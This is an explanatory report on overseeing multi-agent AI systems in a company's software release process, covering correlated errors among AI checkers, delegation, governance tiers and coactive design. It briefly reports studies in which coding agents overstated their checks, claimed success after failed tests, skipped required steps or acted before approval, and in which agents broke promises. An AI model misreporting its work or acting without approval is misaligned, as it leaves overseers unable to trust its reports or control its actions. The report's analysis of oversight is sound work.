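*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, drew on consultations with companies. Coding tools already start worker agents to handle parts of a task, but the consultations found no company deliberately connecting agents across several business functions.

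Suppose the company replaces the approving engineer with an approving agent. The release agent works exactly as before, but its level on the ten-level scale changes from 5 to undefined. The scale by Feng and colleagues doesn't distinguish human approvers from machine ones. The important change is that no person now approves releases, and a manager couldn't learn this from either scale.

A lead agent also depends on what its workers report. In 13 of 32 reviews of coding agents' work in *AgentLens* (2026), agents overstated their checks or made claims nobody could verify, such as reporting success after a check had failed. In 11 of the 32, agents skipped required steps or acted before getting approval. An agent that does this isn't working at level 5, even if its designer intended it to. The lead agent should therefore look at the test results itself.

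When the reviewing agent sends changes to the engineer, it assigns work to a person, which no level on the ten-level scale describes. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that agents shift the focus of oversight from commands to allocating attention. In this case, the reviewing agent allocates the engineer's attention.

### The reliability of two checkers

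Suppose the company improves its testing and reviewing agents until each misses only 10% of the week's 20 faulty changes. A change goes out only if both agents pass it. If their misses are independent, 1% of the faulty changes get past both agents (0.1 × 0.1), so on average 0.2 faulty changes reach customers each week, or about 10 a year.

Now suppose that 30% of each agent's misses have a cause that affects both agents. The share of faults that both miss is then

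0.3 × 0.1 + (0.7 × 0.1)² = 0.03 + 0.0049 ≈ 3.5%

This lets through 0.7 faulty changes a week, or about 36 a year. The first term covers faults that both agents miss for a shared reason, and the second covers faults that they miss independently.

The calculation adapts the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975 and which engineers use for backup equipment. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, define β as the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. For two checkers that each miss a share *p* of faults, the joint miss rate is

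β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

Their formula for hardware has the same two terms, with extra fractions because it averages over the time between inspections.

The model shows which improvements are worth most:

| Arrangement | Faulty changes released per week |
|---|---|
| Two checkers, *p* = 10%, β = 30% | 0.70 |
| A third checker with the same *p* and β | 0.61 |
| Two checkers, with β cut to 15% | 0.44 |
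| Two checkers, with *p* cut to 5% | 0.32 |

Adding more checkers of the same kind can never bring the number below 0.6, because the model assumes that a common cause makes them all fail. This assumption is too pessimistic if the third checker is quite different from the others.

Rausand and Lundteigen attribute a common-cause failure to a root cause and a coupling factor, which exposes several components to that cause. In the rounding mistake, the root cause was an ambiguous request, and the coupling factor was the lead agent's plan, which both the code and the tests followed. A reviewing agent from a different AI company would probably have passed the code too if it had worked from the same plan.

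For hardware, one standard checklist gives values of β between 0.5% and 10%, and an older one gives 30% in the worst case. The example's 30% is therefore very high for valves and sensors, but it may not be for AI agents.

### How far models' errors coincide

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, and that AI judges favour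 models similar to themselves.

A company can't use the 60% figure as its value of β, because the figure covers only questions that both models got wrong and doesn't measure how often both are wrong. A reviewing agent that can only pass or block a change can miss a fault in just one way, by passing the change, so the company needs to know whether two agents miss the same faults.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested whether programs written by different coding agents fail on the same inputs. It repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program. In the new experiment, 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language each produced a version. Of these, 48 passed an initial screening, and the researchers ran them on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed together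 on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The human programmers' versions in the 1986 experiment also failed together more often than independence would predict.

Redundancy still reduced failures. When three versions voted on each output, the average fell from 387 to 131 failures per million inputs, and 68% of the possible trios never failed.

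*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit. Across 224 programming problems and twelve models, voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. This was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently, and it was below 30% when all the programs came from one model. Changing the model mattered much more than changing the programming language or the prompt, so a company that wants a second opinion should probably start by using a different model.

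Both experiments tested programs rather than reviewers, but they are also a reason not to assume by default that reviewers make errors independently. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found that GPT and Claude models shared some confident errors, though the comparison used only 46 questions.

The rule for combining verdicts also affects accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the others often outvoted it.

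Letting either agent block a change avoids this problem, because one correct objection is enough. But AI reviewers can also reject correct code, as *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) points out. If each agent wrongly blocks 5% of the company's 980 sound changes, and these errors are independent, together they block about 96 a week. The engineer would need almost five hours to review them.

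Giving the checkers different jobs may make them less alike. *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (2025) describes four agents that each look for different types of bug. The correlations between them were only 0.05 to 0.25, and together they caught 76.1% of the bugs in a test with 99 code samples. These results are encouraging, but some of the low correlation may reflect the division of work. If only one agent looks for security holes, no other agent will look for the ones it misses.

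The company can estimate the overlap between its own agents by running both on 200 past faults. If each misses 10%, they should share about 2 misses if the agents are independent, and about 7 if β is 30%. The chance that independent agents would share 7 or more misses is below 1%, so even this small test would be informative. The test should include faults that customers found, since those the company's checks caught may be easier to detect.

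### Authority in a chain of agents

A checker also needs the authority to stop the work, and a lead agent needs limits on what it can pass to others. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), treats delegation as transferring authority and responsibility along with a task. Either side can be a person or an AI. The paper borrows several ideas from research on human organisations.

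Span of control is the number of workers that one manager can manage effectively. Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents, asking how many an expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. This is a stricter test than whether the engineer can get through her queue. If she can review 20 changes an hour but starts to miss obvious faults after 12, her span is closer to 12. Her span also depends on the work, because a change to the payment code needs closer attention than a new icon.

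An authority gradient, a term from aviation, is a large difference in experience or rank that hinders communication. A senior person may give instructions that are too vague because they overestimate what the junior person knows, and the junior person may not dare to object. Tomašev and colleagues expect similar problems between agents, since models tend to follow instructions and agree with whoever gives them. A coding agent might have enough information to see that "round item prices" is ambiguous and still write the code without asking.

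They also describe a "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that someone carries out without thinking critically about them. In a long chain, every agent may pass on a slightly wrong instruction because each step looks harmless. They propose that agents question a request when the context makes it ambiguous, even if it breaks no rule. Too many questions would tire the people who answer them, so the threshold for asking should depend on how uncertain and serious the case is.

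Scoped permissions limit the damage when this fails. An agent that delegates part of its task should pass on only the permissions needed for that part. The lead agent could let one coding agent edit the rounding code but not the invoice code, and let neither coding agent publish anything. But a coding agent that can't read the invoice code is unlikely to notice when its changes conflict with that code, so the company should restrict editing more tightly than reading, except where the files contain private data.

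If agent A delegates to B, and B delegates to C, A may be unable to inspect C's work. Tomašev and colleagues propose that B verify C's work and send A a signed record of the check. A then has to judge both B's own work and how well B checks C's. In the release function, the lead agent would need evidence that the reviewing agent finds faults, since a signature shows only who approved the change. For very long chains, Tomašev and colleagues propose points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority.

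These proposals cover much that an automation level leaves out, but the paper doesn't test them. Some, such as auctions for tasks and automated contracts that hold payments, are meant for markets where agents work for strangers, so a company running its own agents would have little use for them.

### Governance across organisations

How much of this a company can enforce depends on who runs the other agents. Reid and colleagues therefore distinguish three tiers of governance:

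- **Singular governance.** One organisation governs every agent, as in the release function.
- **Federated governance.** Several organisations run agents under shared rules. This would apply if the company's release agent had to coordinate with a payment provider's agent under a contract.
- **Open environments.** Agents meet with no central authority over them, as when unknown customers send their own agents to the shop.

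The release agent could work at level 5 in all three tiers. In the first, the company can read every agent's logs and shut down any agent. In the second, it can do this to another organisation's agents only if the agreement allows it, and in the third it usually can't. A company can also move up a tier without noticing, because customers may start using agents to access a service designed for people.

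Reid and colleagues then examine four governance practices that come under stress when agents interact:

| Practice | Purpose | Difficulty in the release function |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Find which agent caused an outcome and who authorised it | The rounding and invoice changes cause harm only together |
| Authorisation | Ensure that each action has a valid mandate | A coding agent that can't publish may get the release agent to do it |
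| Oversight | Let the people responsible follow the work and intervene | There are too many actions, and the reasons are spread across agents |
| Evaluation | Establish that the system is fit for its purpose | Agents that pass their tests alone may fail together |

Oversight suffers because agents act faster than people can review, and adding agents increases the number of actions to check. Reviewers start to trust the output too readily or approve it by reflex, and this can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum load for each reviewer, and slowing the agents or adding reviewers when the load exceeds it. They also suggest adding known faults to the review queue to see whether reviewers catch them.

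The second is legibility. Even if every agent keeps a clear log, no one can tell from any single log why the shop charged 33 instead of 32. The reviewer has to piece the reason together from the lead agent's plan, the code and the tests. A standard form for every handoff, with the goal, the task and the relevant context, would help. The company can measure legibility by asking an engineer to reconstruct a finished release, then recording how long it takes and what she gets wrong.

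Hiring more reviewers solves the first problem but can worsen the second. If five engineers receive changes at random, two clashing changes will go to different engineers 80% of the time. The company could avoid this by having one engineer review every change to a given part of the shop, although she might then have too many to review.

Reid and colleagues offer a list of optional controls. Their framework helps a company find gaps, but the company still has to test whether a control works in its own system.

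### When machine supervisors work well

The case for machine reviewers is strong where speed and coverage matter. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested agents on 1,000 past changes to open-source software, each with a bug that people had confirmed. Human reviewers had found half of the bugs before the change was merged, and people found the other half later. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs within its top five comments, up from 47.7% for a model five months older. A review took 9.8 minutes on average and cost $2.97. Reviewing all 1,000 of the company's weekly changes would therefore cost about $3,000, and many reviews could run at once.

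The agent found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, but only 64.2% of those they had missed. People and agents therefore find some of the same bugs hard. Together they would catch 82.1%, compared with 86% if their misses were independent. Even 82.1% may be too high if people read the agent's comments before doing their own review. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers who received AI reviews found more low-severity problems but no more high-severity ones.

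Agents also don't get tired, so the thousandth review of the week should be about as careful as the first. But they can be consistently wrong. They did worse on large changes and on bugs that, like the clash between rounding and invoices, weren't visible in the change itself. Their performance also fell by up to 25.5% on a large company's private code.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should replace human inspection altogether. It concedes that an agent may silently approve a change where an unsure person would speak up. To address this, it proposes that several agents, perhaps using different models, must all agree before a change goes out. This would help, but the evidence on shared errors suggests that it would help less than the same number of independent checks.

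A more reliable safeguard is a fixed standard that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that AI review of AI-written code is unreliable without such a standard. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem used Lean as theirs. The company could create a partial standard by having finance supply correct totals for a few hundred sample orders, which every payment change would have to reproduce. For changes with no such standard, a machine's approval is safer when the company can quickly reverse the release.

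The checks also need testing. In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026), the person in charge didn't trust a test just because it passed, so the project recreated known failures and confirmed that the corresponding tests failed. The company could do the same by putting the rounding mistake back into a copy of the shop and seeing whether either agent blocks it.

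## Joint activity and coactive design

Suppose the reviewing agent blocks the rounding mistake. The release agent has to hold the change, somebody has to ask the product manager what customers should pay, and the on-call engineer needs to know that a corrected version may go out during her shift. The release can still go wrong even if everyone does their own part well, because they also have to coordinate while they work.

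The psychologist Herbert Clark studied this kind of work in conversations and compared it to playing a duet. A pianist playing alone decides when to start and how fast to go. In a duet, these decisions depend on the other player too, so a pianist may press the same keys as in a solo and still be doing something quite different. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, point out that the two players must coordinate content by playing the same piece, and process by starting together and adjusting to each other's tempo.

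A level of automation describes the release agent as if it worked alone. It specifies whether the agent waits for approval before publishing, but not whether it avoids publishing while an on-call engineer is making a repair.

### What people need in order to work together

Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) extended Clark's account to relay races, road traffic and high-school football in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*. They call work joint activity if the parties intend to work together and what each one does depends on what the others do. Two researchers who each write half a paper and then combine the halves are only working in parallel. Two coding agents that fix unrelated bugs are also working in parallel, and Thompson would have called their work pooled.

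People in joint activity make a usually unspoken agreement to coordinate, which Klein and colleagues call a Basic Compact. Suppose Bob doesn't know the way home from a party and follows Alice's car. Alice has to drive more slowly than she would like and avoid complicated shortcuts, and each has to tell the other before leaving the convoy. If a friend makes the arrangement for them, neither can be sure what the other agreed to. If Alice then takes several side streets, Bob may decide she is lost and turn off, and she may circle back to look for him.

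The parties also have to be predictable enough for others to plan around them, and they have to accept direction when conditions change. They need common ground too, meaning the knowledge and assumptions that they share and know they share. Common ground lets a relay runner shout "stick" instead of explaining where the next runner should put their hand. Some of it comes from what people knew beforehand, and the rest from what has happened since they started and what they can see now. Because people see different things as the work goes on, they repeatedly lose common ground and have to repair it. Klein and colleagues therefore don't think a team can establish it permanently by writing everything down.

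One kind of breakdown is so frequent that they call it fundamental. In the release function, it might start when the approving engineer assumes the night shift knows about the payment change. The on-call engineer doesn't know about it or realize that she should, so she doesn't ask. The approving engineer takes her silence as a sign that she knows.

Something similar happened on a flight from Dallas to Miami. The airline's dispatcher rerouted the aircraft around a line of thunderstorms, and the captain and the first air traffic control centre agreed. The next centre rejected the new route and put the aircraft back on the old one. The captain accepted this second change, assuming that the controller knew about the storms. The dispatcher was looking after about 30 other flights and didn't know about it. The aircraft circled behind the storms until it ran low on fuel and the crew decided to fly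 through them.

Klein and colleagues doubt that having people report back what they understood would generally prevent such breakdowns. In one of their examples, a man asked an associate to send a colleague his "presentation". She sent the slides but not the handouts, because she didn't think of the handouts as part of it. She could have sincerely confirmed that she had done what he asked. He would have done better to explain that the colleague was going to run the same session. Similarly, the product manager could have written that nobody should pay more than half a unit above the exact total. The customer who paid 33 for an order worth 31.80 paid 1.20 too much, which is over that limit.

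### Making automation a team player

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) turned these requirements into a list for designers. Several of the challenges directly concern the release function.

Agents have to reveal their status and intentions. Klein and colleagues describe a flight simulator study in which pilots had programmed altitude limits for a landing on one runway before air traffic control moved them to the parallel runway. When the pilots entered the change, the software deleted the altitude limits, and the only sign was that two indications disappeared from the display. Of 18 experienced pilots, 4 never noticed or understood the deletion, and 12 of the other 14 couldn't recover before the aircraft broke the limits. A human co-pilot would have known that the limits still applied. The release agent could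 make the same kind of mistake if one person told it to hold all payment changes and another then gave it a new schedule.

Agents also have to be predictable, which can conflict with making them adaptable. If the release agent learns to publish at whatever time suits the current workload, an engineer who expects payment changes at 16:00 may not be watching when one goes out at 19:00.

The usual way to manage people's attention is an alarm that goes off at a fixed threshold, but such alarms tend to come too early and annoy people or too late to be useful. Controllers in space shuttle mission control did better by listening to a colleague's audio channel to judge how busy he or she was before interrupting.

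All of this coordination takes time, and another of the challenges is to limit that time. A 400-metre relay usually has 4 runners. A team of 24 would have fresher runners, but would lose more time passing the baton than it gained.

In 2004, Klein, Woods and colleagues thought that no automation "today or on the horizon" could fully enter into a Basic Compact. Language models can now do some of what seemed out of reach then, such as discussing a goal or asking what a colleague already knows. But an agent that can make an agreement may still not keep it. In *CooperBench*, broken promises and promises that nobody could check accounted for about a third of the failures examined. Enforcing important limits outside the agent is therefore useful, and Klein and colleagues also recommend it. For example, the company's servers could refuse any payment change at night that lacks a particular approval,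 which would work even if the release agent had forgotten the rule.

### Observability, predictability and directability

Designers still need to turn "be a team player" into something they can build. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) had already named two basic characteristics: people can see what an automated agent is doing and will do next, and they can redirect it. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) then argued that levels of autonomy are an incomplete basis for designing human-machine teams, largely because they leave out how the members depend on one another.

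The same group, based mainly at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), developed a full method. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) starts from the difference between hard and soft interdependence. Interdependence is hard when a party can't do the work without help, as when a robot that can lift 50 pounds has to move something heavier. It is soft when help would only make the work faster or more reliable, as when somebody mentions that it has started to rain. In the release function, the release agent can't judge code, so it has a hard dependency on the reviewing agent's verdict. A warning from the on-call engineer that the servers are busy would be soft support. Johnson and colleagues have the impression that great teams differ from good ones mostly in how they handle soft interdependence, but they give no data.

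To support either kind, the parties need three things:

- **Observability.** Others can see the relevant parts of a party's state and of its knowledge about the work, and can interpret what they see.
- **Predictability.** Others can rely on a party's actions when they plan their own.
- **Directability.** Parties can influence one another's behaviour, through commands but also through suggestions and warnings.

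Each applies in both directions, so the release agent must also be able to see whether the on-call engineer is busy. A designer should provide only enough of each to support the chosen relationships, since too much information can be as bad as too little.

Johnson and colleagues want interdependence to shape what the machine does from the start. As Feigh and Pritchett also noted, dividing up a job creates new coordination work. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person with a guide dog. The dog finds a safe path, but the person now needs a way to tell it where to go. Similarly, when the company brought in a reviewing agent to save the engineer's time, somebody then needed to know what the agent hadn't checked. If the designers notice this need only after building the agent, it may have no way to report what it hasn't checked.

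### The steps of an interdependence analysis

The main tool of coactive design is a table, which a designer fills in and uses as follows:

1. Break the work into tasks and subtasks, as in an ordinary task analysis.
2. Next to each subtask, list the capacities it requires. These are knowledge, skills, abilities and resources, including time.
3. Add a set of columns for each way the team could do the work. Each set has one column for the performer and one for every other party who might support the performer.
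4. Colour each cell according to what that party can contribute.
5. Look for performers who lack a capacity, performers who are unreliable, and places where two parties' abilities overlap.
6. Decide which relationships to support, and write down who must be able to observe, predict or direct what.
7. Build something that meets these requirements, check whether it has disturbed any other relationship, and revise the table.

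The colours mean different things in the two types of column:

| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Could make the work more reliable |
| Orange | Has some capacity, but not enough | Provides help that the performer must have |
| Red | Has no capacity | Can't help |

Johnson and colleagues illustrate the steps with an earlier robot, built by Fong, that could steer around obstacles but couldn't always tell whether it could drive over one. The robot is rated yellow for this capacity, and so is its human supporter, who could make it more reliable. If the designer wants to use that support, the person has to see the obstacle (observability), the robot has to ask before it goes on (predictability), and the person's answer has to change what the robot does (directability).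 Fong met all three requirements with a handheld screen that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question.

### Releasing a change at night

At 02:00 a payment change is waiting to go out. The approving engineer went home at 18:00, and an on-call engineer is on duty. With the release agent as the performer, the table might look like this:

| Capacity needed | Release agent (performer) | Reviewing agent | Approving engineer | On-call engineer |
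|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge how risky the code is | Red | Orange | Yellow | Yellow |
| Know what customers should pay | Red | Red | Red | Red |
| Publish the change | Green | Red | Red | Green |
| Notice wrong charges | Orange | Red | Red | Orange |
| Reverse the change and any linked to it | Yellow | Yellow | Red | Yellow |

The release agent needs the reviewing agent's verdict on the code. Either engineer could catch some of the faults the reviewing agent misses, but the approving engineer would have to do so before going home.

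Every cell in the row about what customers should pay is red. These four parties can't tell whether a payment change is correct, even by working together. The product manager can, so the company has to either involve her or get written guidance from her.

The release agent can publish without help, but the on-call engineer might tell it which hours are quiet. After publication, the agent can detect crashes but not a wrong total, such as 33 instead of 32. Customers complain to the on-call engineer, who doesn't know what has just changed, so neither the engineer nor the agent can find the cause alone. The agent can restore the old code, but it may overlook a linked change, such as one to the invoices.

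The company could derive these requirements from the table:

| Capacity | Requirement | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Judging risk | The reviewing agent lists what it did not check | Observability |
| Judging risk | Either engineer can hold a change until a person lifts the hold | Directability |
| Knowing the right price | No payment change goes out at night without a sample order whose total the product manager has approved | Predictability |
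| Publishing | The release agent announces each payment change 15 minutes in advance | Predictability |
| Noticing wrong charges | A complaint about a total appears next to the last 24 hours' payment changes | Observability |
| Reversing | The release agent shows all linked changes, and the on-call engineer chooses which to reverse | Observability, directability |
| Reversing | After a reversal, the lead agent stops similar work until a person allows it again | Directability |

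A programmer could build each of these and a tester could check it, but neither could work from "level 7 at night". The on-call engineer's options would also differ from row to row, and no single level would describe them all.

The designer then has to check for side effects. Announcing every change would take too much of the on-call engineer's time, so the release agent announces only payment changes. The holds also create a new dependency. If the on-call engineer goes home without lifting a hold, the day shift may not know why a change is stuck, so the shift handoff needs a list of current holds.

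*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers into six categories, which can serve as a checklist for finding missing requirements. None of the seven requirements above covers one of these categories, monitoring how well the team performs. To address this, the company could add a rule to record the time between the first complaint and the reversal. The categories also fitted 412 of another 448 requirements (92%), so they seem fairly complete, but this doesn't establish that teams do better when their systems meet the requirements.

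### Evidence from a robotics competition

The main evidence for coactive design comes from the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition run by the US military's research agency to develop robots for disaster response. In the first phase, the Virtual Robotics Challenge of 2013, each team remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. The robot had to walk over mud and debris, connect a hose and open a valve, and drive a car. Teams had 30 minutes for each of five versions of every task, and worked with a network delay of at least half a second.

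Johnson and colleagues used their method to design IHMC's entry, which came first of 26 teams with 52 points out of 60. The runner-up scored 39. DARPA had limited the bandwidth to encourage autonomous robots, but IHMC chose to use some of it to keep the operator involved. The team lost little by doing so, since its bandwidth score was 95 and the highest among the nine leading teams was 99.

The hose task shows how the method affected the design. The team first recorded the steps for grasping and lifting the hose as a script, so that the robot could repeat them automatically. The script often failed because the robot couldn't reliably position its hand and had no way to check its own grip, as the analysis table had indicated. The team then made the script run one step at a time and display each step in advance. This let the operator see a mistake coming, but the operator could only abort and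 start again. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

The team ran 50 scripts in the five hose tasks, and half of them needed no intervention. Eight failed, but the operator and robot recovered every time by trying again or doing the step differently. A designer who only chose a level of automation for the script might well have stopped at the first version, which was the most automated.

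In the hose tasks, the operator gave 99% of arm commands by dragging a virtual arm on the screen, which was much easier than controlling each joint separately. The joint controls accounted for only 1% of commands, but three of the five runs would have failed without them, so average use didn't show how much they mattered. For the same reason, the company should be careful before it removes a manual way to reverse a release just because people hardly ever use it.

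IHMC continued to do well when the competition moved to real robots. *Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* (Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues, 2017) reports that the team came first or second in all three phases. Other teams reached similar designs. The Robot Report noted that Carnegie Mellon's team, which came third in the 2015 finals, divided the work between operator and robot much as IHMC did. Romay (2016) describes two more finalists that let operators adjust the robot's autonomy while working, which made manipulation tasks faster and more reliable. *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Norton, Ober and colleagues, 2017) correlated the teams' methods with their results and found that a balance between the operator's capabilities and the robot's was associated with better performance.

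This is fairly strong evidence for letting people see and redirect what a robot is doing, but much weaker evidence for the table. IHMC also put a lot of effort into its walking software and may have had better engineers. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a creative designer could have invented the same features without their method. They report no controlled comparison with a design based on levels, and the correlations from the finals come from teams that differed in many other ways.

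Such a comparison would be feasible for software. Several groups of engineers could receive the same agents and the same week of changes. Half the groups would choose an automation level for each pair of person and agent, and the other half would fill in an interdependence table. Researchers could then plant the same faults in every group's system and measure how long each group took to reverse them.

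### Large teams and agents with other owners

In the virtual challenge, the analysis covered one operator and one robot. The release function has eight kinds of party, counting each kind of agent once. Any of the eight could in principle perform a task with support from any of the other seven, which makes 8 × 7 = 56 pairs. For 20 subtasks, the designer would have to consider 1,120 pairs, compared with 40 for a team of two.

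Most of these cells would be red, and the designer could save time by leaving out parties who seem irrelevant. If only two parties could plausibly perform a task, 14 pairs remain. But the table for the night release left out the product manager, who was the only person who knew the answer. The red row revealed the omission only because somebody had listed "know what customers should pay" as a capacity. If the list had included only technical skills, the table would have shown no serious gaps in the team.

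Looking at pairs can also hide an overload. The on-call engineer could help in four of the five rows, but probably not in all four at once during an outage. Since time counts as a capacity, the designer could draw up a second table for a busy night, and perhaps more for other situations, but this soon becomes a lot of work. The method gives little guidance on how much coordination is worth the effort. Johnson and colleagues say they don't directly address this challenge, although the analysis does help designers focus on the relationships with the largest benefits.

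The method also assumes that the parties want to work together. This is reasonable inside one company, but less so when a customer's shopping agent deals with the release function's products. That agent may seek the lowest price and has no reason to reveal its strategy. The two sides still share some interests, such as completing a valid order.

In Klein and colleagues' example of road traffic, drivers who have never met and have different destinations coordinate well enough to avoid most collisions because they follow the same rules and use standard signals. The company could similarly publish rules for outside agents and make its own agents' behaviour easy to predict. It can't rely on the other side to do the same, so it should also calculate every total itself and refuse an order that doesn't match.

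### One company's norms for human-agent teams

Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes how some of its own staff work with several agents at once, and it also promotes a product for such teams. It reports successes, such as agents that handled 500 bug fixes on their own, but no failure rates and no comparison with teams that worked differently. It is therefore more useful as a description of the practice than as evidence that the practice works.

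Many of the norms resemble the requirements of coactive design. Staff discuss work in channels that are open within the organisation by default, because an agent has only the information it can find in writing. This is a form of observability. It would have helped with the rounding mistake if the product manager had posted what she agreed with finance. Teams also keep a roster of what each person and agent is responsible for, which makes it easier to predict who will do what.

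Anthropic favours sharing much more information than Johnson and colleagues do. This makes sense for agents, which can read enormous amounts of text, but not for people, who can't. Anthropic's teams therefore have agents batch their questions, repeat the context a person needs, and limit how much each person sees at once. Some teams have an agent whose only job is to decide what deserves people's attention. That agent would have the same weakness as the company's reviewing agent, since people couldn't easily tell what it had left out.

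The account covers directability less fully. People set the long-term goals, choose which agents may propose new projects, and correct the agents' work. But Anthropic doesn't explain who may stop an agent that is already acting, or what happens when two people give it conflicting orders. These rules would be among the most important for a release at 02:00.

Anthropic's teams also give an agent more autonomy on a particular type of task after repeated successes. This is close to setting a level of automation for each task, and it seems a sensible use of levels as long as the team knows how many successes to require. In the release function, 2% of changes have a serious fault. An agent that published everything without checking would still have a 36% chance of publishing 50 changes in a row without a serious fault (0.98⁵⁰). The company would have to require about 150 in a row to bring that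 chance below 5%.

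## Rasmussen's account of how organisations drift towards accidents

A company that gives an agent more autonomy after each run of successes has little reason to take any back while nothing goes wrong. Over a year, many such small steps can make a function much riskier, even if each one seemed reasonable. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen thought that major accidents often develop this way. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he cited court reports on disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl and concluded that they came from a gradual shift in how organisations behaved under pressure to cut costs, rather than from a coincidence of independent failures.

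### From government to the work itself

Rasmussen describes the control of a dangerous process as a stack of levels. Decisions go down the stack and information about their results comes up:

| Level | Passes down | Information from below | In the release function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Laws | Safety reviews, accident analyses | Consumer law |
| Regulators and associations | Regulations | Incident reports | Payment rules |
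| Company | Policy | Operations reviews | Budgets and targets |
| Management | Plans | Logs and work reports | Staffing and risk thresholds |
| Staff | Actions | Observations and data | Engineers and agents |
| Work | | | Code that charges customers |

*Designing System Reforms* calls this two-way flow "vertical integration" and explains that a breakdown in it can lead to a loss of control.

Researchers usually study one level at a time, with political scientists and lawyers studying the top levels and engineers the bottom ones. Rasmussen found that such studies helped to design tools for individual workers but together didn't explain the whole system. When his colleagues improved safety in one place, people often adapted in ways that cancelled the improvement. The levels also change at different speeds. US regulators typically needed 6 to 10 years to write a detailed safety rule, whereas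 a company may replace the model behind its agents several times a year.

A level of automation describes only the bottom two rows of the table. It can show that the engineer approves every risky change, but not that a manager decided which changes count as risky.

### The Zeebrugge ferry

On 6 March 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left its berth in Zeebrugge, Belgium, at 18:05 with its bow doors open and capsized about 20 minutes later. *Learning from the past for pro-activity* (Praetorius, Lundh and Lützhöft, 2011) reports 188 deaths, while Human Reliability, a consultancy, reports 193. The official investigation held both the crew and the shipping company responsible.

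Rasmussen drew the causes of the ferry accident as a tree spanning six areas of work, from ship design to crossing schedules. The ferry was less stable because a shipyard had added heavy equipment, trucks routinely carried excess loads, and it took too many passengers. Other causes affected how it docked and left. Managers had transferred the ferry to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the one in Calais, so the docking procedure had to change. The crew worked under time pressure and fell into unsafe shortcuts.

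An investigator can easily see afterwards how these causes combined, but the person who scheduled the crossings had no particular reason to ask what the trucks weighed, and everyone was trying to save money in their own department. An ordinary lapse was then enough to cause the accident. Rasmussen thought that if that lapse had not happened, another would very likely have caused the accident at another time.

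Rasmussen also thought that investigators blame individuals too readily. People almost never follow written procedures to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by "working according to rules". After an accident, an investigator can therefore nearly always find someone who broke a rule.

### Three boundaries

Rasmussen pictured work as a point that moves around inside three boundaries:

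- **Economic failure.** Beyond this boundary, the work costs more than the organisation can afford.
- **Unacceptable workload.** Beyond this one, people can't keep up.
- **Acceptable performance.** Beyond this one, people may lose control of the work and have an accident.

Managers push the point away from economic failure, and workers push it away from excessive effort. Both pressures tend to move it towards the third boundary. It also wobbles, like a molecule in a gas, as people try small variations. Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021) notes that the point represents people's behaviour rather than the state of the system, so it can move while all the equipment works normally.

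A safety campaign moves work back from the boundary of safe operation, but only while it lasts. A wider safety margin may not last either, because people tend to use it up. Rasmussen cites studies in which drivers compensated for anti-lock brakes. He thought the most promising remedy was to show people where the boundary is and let them practise working near it.

That is difficult when a system has several layers of defence, because nothing visible happens when one layer fails. How far one person can safely go depends on whether other people have maintained their layers. In the release function, an engineering manager might relax the reviews because the on-call engineers can reverse a bad change. An operations manager might cut the number of on-call engineers because the reviews catch most faults. Either decision could be safe without the other.

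The operating point can also jump suddenly when an organisation has no slack. *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) describes a hospital where a patient couldn't leave the operating room because the recovery room was full. One patient in the recovery room needed an intensive care bed, the patient in that bed needed a ward bed, and the patient in the ward bed was waiting for a relative to take him home. Normally, a late relative would not have affected surgery. Similarly, one engineer's sick day could greatly affect a release function with no spare staff.

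### How to draw an AcciMap

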